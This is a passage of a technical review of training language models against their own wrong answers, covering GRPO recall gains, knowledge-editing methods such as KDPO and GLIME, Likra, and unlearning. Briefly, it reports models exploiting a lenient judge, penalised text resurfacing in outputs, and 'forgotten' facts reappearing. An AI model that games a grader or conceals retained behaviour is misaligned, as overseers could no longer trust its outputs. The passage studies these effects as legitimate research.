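Wording may also account for some of the gains measured by the judge. To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted no answer that the annotators rejected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to get wrong answers past it. But it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after. Accuracy in these samples therefore rose 14 points by the judge's grades, from 45% to 59%, but only 8 points by the annotators', from 56% to 64%. The samples are too small for a precise correction, but the benchmark gains probably overstate the improvement in recall.

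### Later experiments

Yue and Vance tested two of the same models and found much less improvement in recall. With graders that had the correct answers, for every hundred new questions, training turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. When they blocked "I don't know", the trained models' accuracy was within half a percentage point of the untrained models', excluding runs that had collapsed into constant refusal.

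However, Yue and Vance used only 750 questions and about 31,000 sampled answers per training run, whereas Yang and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions and 400,000 answers. Yue and Vance also penalised departures from the original model 200 times as heavily. Either difference could explain why so few answers changed.

Removing that penalty is risky if the grader makes mistakes. In two of the Llama runs without the penalty, a lenient judge rewarded many wrong answers, and accuracy on new TriviaQA questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. Two Qwen runs under the same conditions gained 1.4 points.

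The closest thing to a replication, *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also found little transfer. It used the method of Yang and colleagues as a baseline. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA. Qwen3-8B gained between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

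This task was different, though, because the prompts included up to ten retrieved fact triples, chosen so that none contained the answer. A model trained on such prompts may learn to use the triples rather than its own memory. The result shows that the gains depend on the training set-up, but it doesn't overturn the original finding on single-fact questions.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that fresh samples alone are enough. They reproduced five methods for making models more factual, three using on-policy reinforcement learning and two using preference data collected in advance. When they applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the choice between on-policy and offline training made little difference, and almost none of the results were significantly better than the original model's. They blame the rewards,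 which favoured length, brevity or format over accuracy. The comparison didn't include the method of Yang and colleagues, and one of its two short-answer benchmarks was SimpleQA, where that method had also failed.

### Side effects

Yang and colleagues tested only factual questions. Ying and colleagues also tested a model trained with their version of the method on five general benchmarks, and found little damage. Accuracy fell from 92.04% to 91.28% on grade-school maths and from 75.99% to 75.20% on following instructions, and stayed at 70.84% on MMLU's exam questions. On two sets of competition problems, one score fell by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, and the other didn't change. But the training had also barely changed the model's factual answers, so these results are little evidence of how much damage more effective training would do.

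Letting the model reason before it answers introduces another problem, because GRPO rewards the whole response if the final answer is correct, including any false statements along the way. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, turned such statements from six models into multiple-choice questions and measured how often each model chose the false statement before and after training rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set. The effect was about as strong when the model had corrected itself later in the same response.

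It was also strongest on the hardest questions, the kind that contributed most to Yang and colleagues' gains. When only one response in a group is correct, GRPO gives that response a large advantage, which also reinforces any false statements in it. Yang and colleagues required a short answer without reasoning, which leaves no room for such statements.

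## Editing single facts with the model's current answer as the negative

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained model by adjusting some of its weights, which takes much less compute than retraining it. Each edit consists of a question and the target answer the model should give. The edited model should also give that answer when the question is reworded, and its other answers should stay the same.

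*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) presents knowledge direct preference optimization (KDPO), a variant of DPO that trains the model to prefer the target answer to whatever it currently answers. The method dates from June 2024, so it is an early form of training against self-generated negatives, and like GRPO it updates the negatives as the model changes. After 100 edits, the models gave the target answers about nine times in ten, but roughly half of the answers that should have stayed the same also changed.

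### Changing Messi's birthplace

The paper's example is the prompt "Lionel Messi was born in the city of", with the false target "Milan, Italy" (Messi was born in Rosario, Argentina). Editing benchmarks often use false targets because the model is unlikely to give them before training. These benchmarks test whether training can change an answer, so a high score doesn't mean the model has become more accurate.

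KDPO handles each edit as follows.

1. Copy the model, to serve as the DPO reference.
2. Generate the model's current answer by greedy decoding.
3. Stop if that answer matches the target.
4. Otherwise, take eight training steps with the current answer as the negative, then return to step 2.

If the model switched from Rosario to Buenos Aires after the first cycle, Buenos Aires would become the next negative. The loop runs for at most ten cycles, but an edit took about four cycles and 29 training steps on average. Training changed only one layer of the model.

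Step 2 uses teacher forcing, which means that when the model predicts each token of its answer, it is given the target's earlier tokens instead of its own. Suppose that each word is one token. The model first predicts "Rosario", and would normally continue with "Argentina". KDPO instead gives it the prompt followed by the target's first token, "Milan", which leads it to predict "Italy". The negative is then "Rosario, Italy", an answer the model would probably never give in full.

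The loss has the same form as in DPO, but the gap between the two answers becomes

$$g_\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(t^w_k \mid x, t^w_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(t^l_k \mid x, t^w_{<k})\Big]$$

where $t^w_k$ and $t^l_k$ are the $k$-th tokens of the target and the negative, $t^w_{<k}$ is the target's tokens before that position, and $K$ is the length of both answers. In the example, the second token is "Italy" in both answers and follows the same text, so its two terms cancel. Only the choice between Milan and Rosario remains to be trained.

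Standard DPO would use "Rosario, Argentina" as the negative and lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario". That could weaken the model's knowledge of where Rosario is, a fact unrelated to the edit. Rozner and colleagues use the example to explain the risk and don't measure the link between Rosario and Argentina.

Teacher forcing should also reduce squeezing, because the two tokens at each position come from the same softmax even after the answers diverge.

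### Damage after 100 and 500 edits

Rozner and colleagues made 100 edits in a row and tested the model after the last one. The main comparison is with FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer on the target without a negative. The scores are averages over four datasets, and edit success covers both the original and reworded questions.

| Model | Edit success, KDPO | Edit success, FT-M | Locality, KDPO | Locality, FT-M |
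|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.1 | 80.0 | 43.9 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.8 | 93.1 | 50.8 | 32.8 |

Locality would be 100 if none of the model's other answers changed. A score of 41.7 means that about 58% of the answers in the locality tests changed after only 100 edits. Some of those questions are close to the edited facts, so the figure doesn't apply to everything the model knows. Some of the changed answers may also have been wrong to begin with. Even so, 41.7 is good only in comparison with FT-M, which changed about nine answers in ten.

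Broad benchmarks can fail to show this damage. After 100 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, LLaMA2-7B had a locality of 45.6, but its score on MMLU's exam questions went from 41.24% to 41.32%.

The damage became visible after 500 edits from a dataset of false facts. HellaSwag and Winogrande are tests of common sense.

| LLaMA2-7B | HellaSwag | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 75.99 | 69.06 | 41.24 |
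| KDPO | 76.28 | 70.48 | 38.83 |
| Standard DPO | 73.74 | 66.61 | 35.68 |
| FT-M | 61.55 | 66.37 | 31.93 |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The unedited model scored only 16 points above that. Editing with KDPO erased about 15% of this margin, standard DPO about a third, and FT-M more than half.

KDPO's advantage over standard DPO also depends on the number of edits. After 100 edits, the two methods were about even. After 500 edits from the false-fact dataset, KDPO's locality in LLaMA2-7B was 47.9, compared with 28.0 for standard DPO, and KDPO's edit success was also higher.

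The same comparison seems to contain a copying error for ZsRE. It gives KDPO a locality of 50.5 in LLaMA2-7B after 500 edits, but all four of KDPO's scores are identical to those in the row for another dataset. The paper's main results give a locality of 38.9, which is lower than standard DPO's 41.8. KDPO still had higher edit success, at 92.1 compared with 81.4.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of refreshing the negative. Unlike standard DPO, KDPO refreshes the negative, generates it with the target's tokens as context and scores it in that context, and the experiments don't vary these differences one at a time. The comparison with FT-M is even less informative about negatives, because KDPO also uses a reference model and stops training once the answer is right.

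### What suppressing the old answer adds

*CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It takes two existing editors, MEMIT and PMET, and adds a step that removes the old answer. Both editors write a new fact by changing the model's internal representation of the subject. CoME calculates the change that would write the old answer, sets aside the part that seems to carry general language ability, and subtracts the rest.

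After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, another dataset of false facts, this step raised edit success in all four combinations of editor and model, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. Success on reworded questions rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points. But locality fell in all four, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, even though Jung, Seo and colleagues had limited the removal to the 20% of values it affected most to protect it. On ZsRE the results were mixed. Suppressing the old answer therefore seems to help a little with the edited fact and do a little harm elsewhere.

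Too much suppression also hurts the edit itself. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieves the new fact, adds it to the prompt, and makes the first token of the old answer less probable during generation, without changing the weights. The model gave the new answer to 89.8% of ZsRE questions with no suppression, 95.4% at a strength of 0.2, and 86.9% at 0.5. Locality stayed above 99% throughout, because a separate classifier decides whether a question concerns an edited fact.

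That paper also shows how much repeated weight edits can damage a model. After 1,000 edits, the MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 23.5% with MEMIT and to 36.6% with AlphaEdit, a newer editor designed to protect existing knowledge. With LightEdit, the score was 68.0%.

Penalising the current answer can backfire when the model already partly knows the new fact. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts covering the old and new versions of 8,819 facts that had changed over time. They then used the model's own responses as DPO negatives. In 85.2% of the pairs, the rejected response was factually correct and differed from the preferred one only in style.

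Standard DPO lowered overall accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the preference in the pairs that differed only in style and gave those pairs a smaller weight, chosen so that their effect on style would cancel that of the other pairs at the start of training. Accuracy then rose to 98.2%. The model also learned to give the old fact when asked about the earlier period, which it couldn't have done if training had erased that fact.

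KDPO is less exposed to this problem because teacher forcing keeps the negative close to the target's wording and length. But its stopping rule requires the answers to match exactly, so KDPO could still penalise "Firenze" when the target is "Florence".

### Protecting the other answers

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, take the opposite approach to KDPO and don't single out the old answer for a penalty. For a target that is a single token $w$, the loss is

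$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit}(\alpha) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_\theta(w))\big) + \lambda_{\text{nt}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q_\theta) + \lambda_{\text{prefix}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}$$

where

- $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha$ is the probability at which training stops promoting the target, set to 0.85;
- $q_\theta$ is the model's distribution over all the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the same distribution before editing;
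- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}$ penalises changes in the model's predictions within the question itself, and the two $\lambda$ constants set the weights.

Suppose Rosario starts with a probability of 0.90 and Milan with 0.01. Once Milan reaches 0.85, the other tokens share the remaining 0.15. If their proportions stay the same, Rosario ends up at about 0.14 and is still the second most likely token.

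After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, KLOD's locality was 44.75, compared with 1.87 for LocFT-BF, a strong fine-tuning method without these protections. Both methods succeeded on over 99% of the edits. KLOD did worse on reworded questions (47.37% compared with 55.83%), although in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did better on both measures. Jeong and colleagues trained on all the edits together, in shuffled batches, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for KDPO. But they show that an editor can greatly improve locality without using a negative.

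*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, September 2026) describes GLIME, a method that uses a preference loss for another purpose, to keep the model's general writing behaviour stable. GLIME raises the probability of the new answer with ordinary next-token training, and its preference loss never penalises the old answer. The preference pairs come from a general chatbot dataset and are unrelated to the edited facts. In one pair, for example, both responses are about treatments for premature greying.

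GLIME also retrains on a few earlier edits at each step and restricts updates to directions that earlier edits didn't use. Jung, Son and Lim made 1,000 edits in sequence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had the model generate its answers freely. After editing with GLIME, the model gave the new answer 83.0% of the time, and 80.0% of the time when the questions were reworded. The corresponding figures for AlphaEdit were 60.4% and 51.4%. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's remained much more stable.

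Removing the preference loss lowered success on the original questions only slightly, to 82.6%. But the locality score fell from 0.379 to 0.187, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. The full version of GLIME also chose the old answer much less often than AlphaEdit on those questions. Training on unrelated preferences therefore helped the model use the new facts, without penalizing the old ones.

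GLIME's locality score can't be compared directly with KDPO's, because even an unedited model scores well below 1 on GLIME's test. GRACE, an editor that leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 0.714 on that test. If the unedited model's score is close to that, editing with GLIME reduced it by nearly half.

Jung, Son and Lim also found that testing with teacher forcing makes edits look more successful. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% when the model was given the correct earlier tokens and 60.4% when it generated the whole answer itself. The sample outputs in the KDPO paper include fragments such as "us Blue Jackbers" for the target "Columbus Blue Bombers", which suggests that KDPO was also tested with teacher forcing. Its reported edit success of about 90% may therefore be too high.

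### One answer or a shared bias

An edit can replace an answer without removing what made the model give the old one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that edited models often return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. They selected test cases prone to this, so the result doesn't measure how often old answers survive an edit in general.

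An edited model may also give the new answer where it is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then gave them the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed in this way on all four datasets. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that the edits link the subject's name directly to the new answer, largely regardless of the words in between. They didn't test KDPO, but its negatives wouldn't obviously prevent this, because they train the model not to say Rosario and include no examples of when Milan is wrong.

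Popularity bias affects many questions at once. If a model answers "Rome" for a hundred obscure places, editing its answer for Arno corrects only one of them. Editing researchers count a change to any other fact as damage. In an example from *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), a model edited to name Honda as the manufacturer of the iPad should still name Apple as the manufacturer of the iPhone 11. To protect such neighbouring facts, the paper's method trains on one of them alongside each edit.

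Debiasing requires edits to affect other questions too, but only those where the popular answer is wrong. An editor with perfect locality would leave the bias intact on every question it hadn't edited, while one with poor locality might reduce the bias or scramble the answers. Locality scores can't distinguish reduced bias from scrambled answers. One could test for the difference by editing a hundred obscure capitals, then counting how often the model answers "Rome" for places outside the training set, with separate counts for places where "Rome" is wrong and where it is right.

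## What models learn from plausible wrong answers and from text that is only penalised

Training with wrong answers might improve a model's choices on new questions, or it might only make the model memorise those answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that training with a few hundred wrong answers can greatly improve accuracy on new multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) found that a model can memorise text that training only penalised, and that under special conditions the model later becomes slightly more likely to generate this text than if it had never seen it.

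### Scoring answers with two copies of a model

Hamdan and Yuret built a likelihood-ratio model called Likra. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on questions with correct answers and another copy on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, Likra gives each option $a$ the score

$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_+(a \mid q) - \log P_-(a \mid q)$$

and picks the highest. Here $q$ is the question, $P_+$ is the probability under the copy trained on correct answers, and $P_-$ is the probability under the copy trained on wrong ones.

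Bayes' rule explains why this could work. If the two copies modelled correct and wrong answers perfectly, then

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid a, q)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid a, q)} = \frac{P_+(a \mid q)}{P_-(a \mid q)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid q)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid q)}$$

The last factor is the same for every option, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be correct.

Likra trains the second copy to produce wrong answers and subtracts that copy's scores only when evaluating the options. Because nothing is penalised during training, the squeezing effect can't occur, but the results also don't show what DPO would do with the same wrong answers.

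The experiments used two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions, such as which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of several endings best continues a short description. For each training question, Hamdan and Yuret picked a wrong option at random. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Trained on correct answers | Likra |
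|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 59.98% | 66.30% | 81.23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.65% | 64.08% | 80.63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.22% | 54.86% | 73.21% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.23% | 84.68% | 96.33% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.63% | 83.60% | 95.69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.12% | 72.54% | 90.71% |

For Mistral-7B on ARC, Likra's accuracy jumped between 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points with only eight more training updates, while doubling the number of correct answers in training added less than one point on average. The jump was much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the original model, so that wrong answers were the only training data.

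A hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts needed for a thousand new questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already contained the knowledge, but that other plausible answers obscured it. They also measured how each copy's probabilities changed on the test questions. The copy trained on correct answers raised the probability of correct answers, but lowered that of the most probable wrong answer only slightly. The copy trained on wrong answers sharply raised the probability of other wrong answers and lowered that of the correct ones, even though its fine-tuning data included no correct answers.

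Another possible explanation is that the second copy learned what wrong options look like. This is a serious concern for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the correct ones. A copy trained on thousands of machine-written endings could learn to recognise their style. People wrote all the options in ARC, but test writers also have habits that a model could learn. Testing Likra on the options without the questions would show how much of its accuracy comes from such clues.

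### Plausible, irrelevant and unrelated wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret then trained the second copy on three kinds of wrong answers to the ARC questions. For the question about compounds, a plausible wrong answer was "salt water", one of the question's options. An irrelevant one was "reduce the energy requirements", taken from another ARC question. An unrelated one was "is playing the piano", taken from HellaSwag.

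The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. Plausible ones brought accuracy to about 81%, but even unrelated ones brought it to 70%, above the 66% from training on correct answers alone.

This copy was never trained on science distractors, so their style can't explain the 70%. It may instead have learned to predict text unrelated to the question. Its probability for an option would then mostly reflect how common the wording is, and the subtraction would remove the advantage of common wording.

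That would help against popularity bias. Suppose that for Arno the first copy gives Rome a probability of 0.40 and Florence 0.018, while a second copy that ignores the place gives them 0.45 and 0.005. The ratios are 0.9 for Rome and 3.6 for Florence, so Likra picks Florence. For Italy, the first copy might give Rome 0.95 and Florence 0.001. The ratios are then 2.1 and 0.2, so Likra picks Rome. Hamdan and Yuret didn't test such facts. Likra can't easily generate text, so it also needs a list of candidates, which beam search could supply.

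Hamdan and Yuret's comparison supports choosing negatives that fit the question over ones that don't, but it doesn't show that the most probable wrong answer is best. They took their plausible answers from multiple-choice tests, not from the model's own output, and picked among the options without regard to the model's probabilities. In the Arno example, this would be like comparing a city with a phrase about playing the piano, without comparing Rome with Turin. The result strengthens the suspicion that PretrainRL's self-generated negatives beat popular objects mainly because they matched the question type.

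In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of penalising plausible wrong answers, using DPO on maths problems. They trained a separate model to write convincing solutions that reach a wrong answer, then used these as the rejected responses when training three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but the scores in the paper show a smaller gain. The paper calculates its averages by adding up seven benchmark scores and dividing by eight. When the totals are divided by seven, training against the convincing solutions raised the average by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, while training against wrong solutions from ordinary sampling lowered it by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

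Ordinary samples did harm as negatives, but this may not carry over to self-generated short answers. A long solution can be wrong because of an obvious slip, and most of the errors in the sampled solutions were faulty reasoning. The convincing solutions more often contained a wrong fact or theorem. A short answer like "Rome" is already an error of that kind, so it may not need a special model to make it convincing.

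The choice of negatives may also matter less than the quality of the correct answers they are paired with. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that performance depended mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on the rejected ones.

### Passwords that training only penalised

To make one particular text improbable without affecting similar texts, a model has to store something about it. Roger worried that this stored knowledge could appear in the model's other outputs. If engineers penalise an AI system for exploiting a bug in their software, for example, the system might memorise the bug and reproduce it when writing other code.

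Roger tested this in three phases, using Pythia-160M and random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. Training penalised 2,560 of these passwords, showing each 60 times. The word "regular" or "reverse" before a password indicated which behaviour training would reward.

1. The model learned to write random passwords after "regular", which taught it to give each of the 26 tokens about the same probability.
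2. DPO trained it to prefer new random passwords to the 2,560 penalised ones after "regular". Roger froze the upper half of the network's layers during this phase.
3. Next-token training rewarded the model for writing 95% of the penalised passwords after "reverse". The training from the first two phases continued alongside.

The test used the remaining 5%, or 128 passwords. Training had only ever penalised these, and they had never appeared after "reverse". Roger measured

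$$M = \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P_t\big(w_{n,l} \mid \text{reverse},\, w_{n,<l}\big)$$

where

- $w_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of password $n$, and $w_{n,<l}$ is the tokens before it;
- $N$ is the number of passwords and $L$ is their length;
- $P_t$ is the probability at step $t$ of the third phase.

A model with no memory of the passwords would score $\log(1/26)$, or about −3.26. Taking the highest point of the phase makes the score slightly too high, so Roger also calculated the score for random passwords that the model had not memorised. Their scores stayed just below −3.26.

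Over eight runs, the penalised passwords became 13% more probable than chance on average, a small but statistically significant effect. Because $M$ averages over tokens, the 13% seems to apply to each token, whose probability would rise from about 3.8% to 4.3%. A whole password would then be about seven times as probable as chance ($1.13^{16}$). But chance is about one in $4 \times 10^{22}$, so the model would still practically never write one. The rise also faded later in the third phase.

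The effect disappeared when Roger used no prefixes or left the upper layers unfrozen. It occurred only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the penalised ones. In a post about the experiment, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger explains that without freezing, a model could store the passwords in its last layer, where no other context could use them. Roger expects freezing to matter less in much larger models, but calls the experiment a worst-case toy setting.

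Penalising the held-out passwords did not by itself make the model more likely to write them. They became slightly more probable only when training also rewarded the model for writing other penalised passwords.

### Later studies of penalised and discouraged text

Later work hasn't settled how common this is in realistic training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that a method related to DPO made models more likely to reproduce their training data than reinforcement learning from human feedback did. But they measured this on examples that training had marked as good, which leaves open whether the same holds for rejected ones.

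Labelling text as bad is no substitute for penalising it during training. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code labelled "do not use", with ordinary next-token training. The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% when the training code had no warning and 16.7% before fine-tuning. All the rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 outputs per condition, but the increase from 16.7% is large. Next-token training on a document saying that the capital of Arno "is not Rome" could likewise strengthen the link between Arno and Rome.

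*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measured, at several points in training, whether penalties in the loss moved the model towards or away from the answers it would give at the end. When training consisted only of penalties, they moved the model steadily towards those final answers. In DPO, on prompts like the training ones, penalties had no clear effect in either direction, and most of the movement came from the preferred responses. In GRPO, the penalties mainly offset the effect of the rewarded answers. These results describe the direction of training and don't show whether the model retains the penalised text.

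### When the model already holds the wrong answer

Roger's passwords were new to the model, whereas it already gives popular wrong answers. A rough way to compare them is $-\log_2 P$, the number of bits needed to single out a text under the model's probabilities. A random password takes about 75 bits. If Rome has a probability of 0.40 as the capital of Arno, it takes 1.3 bits, and Turin, at 0.0004, takes 11. Penalising Rome therefore gives the model almost nothing new to memorise. Penalising an improbable answer like Turin could teach it an association with Arno that it didn't have, which is one more reason to prefer probable negatives.

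Ordinary factual training also never rewards the model for giving other penalised answers to the same questions, which was the step that brought the passwords out. The risk that Roger demonstrated therefore seems small for self-generated negatives. A more likely problem is that training only hides the wrong answer, as in knowledge editing.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, provide the closest evidence. They used unlearning methods to try to make Llama 3 8B forget facts from its original training, such as the years of major events. One method penalised the text of these facts while training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any recovery on the untrained fifth had to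 come from knowledge still in the weights. For every method, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

Those facts were true, and a false association might behave differently. Training towards Florence also gives the model a competing answer, which the penalty alone doesn't. But the experiment suggests a test. After training a model against popular answers, one could fine-tune it on easy questions whose popular answer is correct, such as the capitals of Italy and France, and see whether it starts answering "Rome" for Arno again.

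A suppressed answer can reappear when the question is asked in another form, even without further training. In *ShadowBench* (2026), researchers trained a model to unlearn facts about Elon Musk. After one pass through the data, its answers no longer matched the original text, but it kept naming Musk while working out answers to indirect questions until training had badly damaged its general abilities.

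Whether a model seems to have forgotten a fact can also depend on the language of the question. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made Llama 3 unlearn invented facts in English. The model passed their test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. A model trained in English not to name Rome as the capital of Arno could therefore still name it when someone asks in Hindi. However, their method removes part of the weights and penalises no answers, so the result may not carry over to DPO. A model trained with DPO failed the test even in English, and its general ability score fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

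## Choosing a cut-off when some rejected answers are correct

Good negatives are wrong answers that the model is likely to give. The model's probabilities show which answers are likely, but they can't separate a common error from a correct answer that is missing from the answer key, because the model may give either one a high probability.

### Two questions under four rules

Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

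- For the capital of Arno, Rome has 0.62, Milan 0.33, Florence (the correct answer) 0.02, Turin 0.01, Pisa 0.004 and Genoa 0.001.
- For the birthplace of an obscure violinist, sixteen wrong cities have 0.05 each and Graz, the correct answer, has 0.04. No other answer reaches 0.01.

| Rule | Negatives for Arno | Negatives for the violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count of five | Rome, Milan, Turin, Pisa, Genoa | Five of the sixteen cities |
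| Cut-off of 0.1 | Rome, Milan | None |
| Cut-off of 0.03 | Rome, Milan | All sixteen cities |
| Most frequent wrong answer in 16 samples | Usually Rome | Whichever city happens to come up most |

For Arno, a fixed count of five rejected answers includes three cities that the model would name only 1.5% of the time in total. In DPO, three-fifths of the pairs would then target errors that hardly ever occur. Penalizing all five answers equally, without pairing them with a correct answer, would be worse because it would strengthen both Rome and Milan, whose probabilities exceed one-fifth.

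A cut-off of 0.1 avoids this, but it selects nothing for the violinist, although the model would name one of the sixteen wrong cities 80% of the time. Selecting nothing matters little if the model doesn't know the answer, because there is no dominant error to suppress and next-token training on Graz can still teach the fact. But if the same sixteen cities come up for every musician, they are popular answers, which can't be identified from a single question. A pool built from the whole question type, like PretrainRL's 20 answers, would include them.

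The cut-off of 0.03 works for both questions only because the numbers are convenient. If the model gave forty wrong cities a probability of 0.02 each in the violinist question, the cut-off would select nothing there either.

### Length, spelling and questions with several answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a cut-off tends to keep short names and drop long ones. Suppose "Rome" is one token with a probability of 0.12, and another wrong answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.15, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The longer answer has a probability of 0.077, so a cut-off of 0.1 keeps only "Rome", even though the model is more likely to start the longer answer than to say "Rome".

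The geometric mean, which Mouiche and Bahi used for their gate, reverses the order, scoring the long name 0.53 and "Rome" 0.12. That overcorrects, because the later tokens of a name are often nearly certain once the model has started it. A cut-off tuned for one of these scores therefore can't be used to set the cut-off for the other.

A model's probability for an answer can be split among several ways of writing it. If "Rome" has probability 0.07, "Roma" 0.05 and "Rome, Italy" 0.04, the model names the city 16% of the time, but none of the three passes a cut-off of 0.1. Grouping equivalent answers and adding their probabilities before applying the cut-off solves this. Grouping also keeps "Firenze" from being rejected as wrong when the answer key says "Florence".

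Grouping doesn't help when a question has several distinct correct answers. Suppose the answer key gives a guitarist's genre as "blues rock", and the model's other answers are "rock" (0.35), "blues" (0.25) and "jazz" (0.03). A cut-off of 0.1 selects "rock" and "blues" as negatives, though both are arguably correct, and leaves out "jazz", the only clear error. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 leaves "rock" as the only negative. A stricter cut-off can increase the share of negatives that are actually correct, because a model's most confident answers are often true.

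### When most of the rejected answers are correct

Yamamoto and Kawahara measured how many of the model's own responses that they used as negatives were wrong. Besides their experiment on facts that change over time, they used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 stories, so the model knew many of the answers before DPO began.

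GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and the preferred responses. The rejected responses came from the newly trained Llama model, which answered each question once in each of two formats. GPT-5-mini then scored each rejected response from 0 to 1 for factual correctness, and a score below 0.5 counted as wrong. On QuALITY, only about 33% of the rejected responses were wrong, so standard DPO penalised about two correct responses for every wrong one. On the changing facts, only 14.8% were wrong, so it penalised almost six correct responses for every wrong one.

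These proportions are probably an extreme case. The basic recipe used the model's output as the rejected response even when that output was the correct option. When answers are short, checking them against the answer key would remove many of the correct ones before training.

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference, reclassifying at most 7% of QuALITY pairs. The method of checking mattered much more. When the judge compared only the two responses, it found about 11% of the multiple-choice responses wrong. The share was about 33% when the judge also had the story and a penalty lowered the score of responses that used less of the story's wording than the preferred response. The penalty may explain some of that increase, because it can push a correct but loosely worded response below 0.5.

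Discarding the pairs with a score of 0.5 or more didn't clearly improve accuracy on QuALITY. The table gives the best result for each method across the learning rates tested.

| Training on QuALITY | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.21% |
| Standard DPO on all pairs | 56.53% |
| Standard DPO on filtered pairs | 56.79% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

The filter limited the damage at the highest learning rate, where standard DPO reached only 52.77% when trained on all pairs and 56.45% when trained on the filtered ones. But the filtered set contained only 12% of the pairs, so much of the benefit may have come from shorter training.

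One reason why filtering wasn't enough is that the remaining pairs still differed in style. In the multiple-choice format, rejected responses averaged 135 words and preferred ones 61, so even a pair with a real factual difference also trained the model to write less. Style-debiased DPO instead keeps the pairs with correct rejected responses and reverses their preference, with a weight $w$ that initially cancels the effect of style:

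$$Np - w\,N(1-p) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

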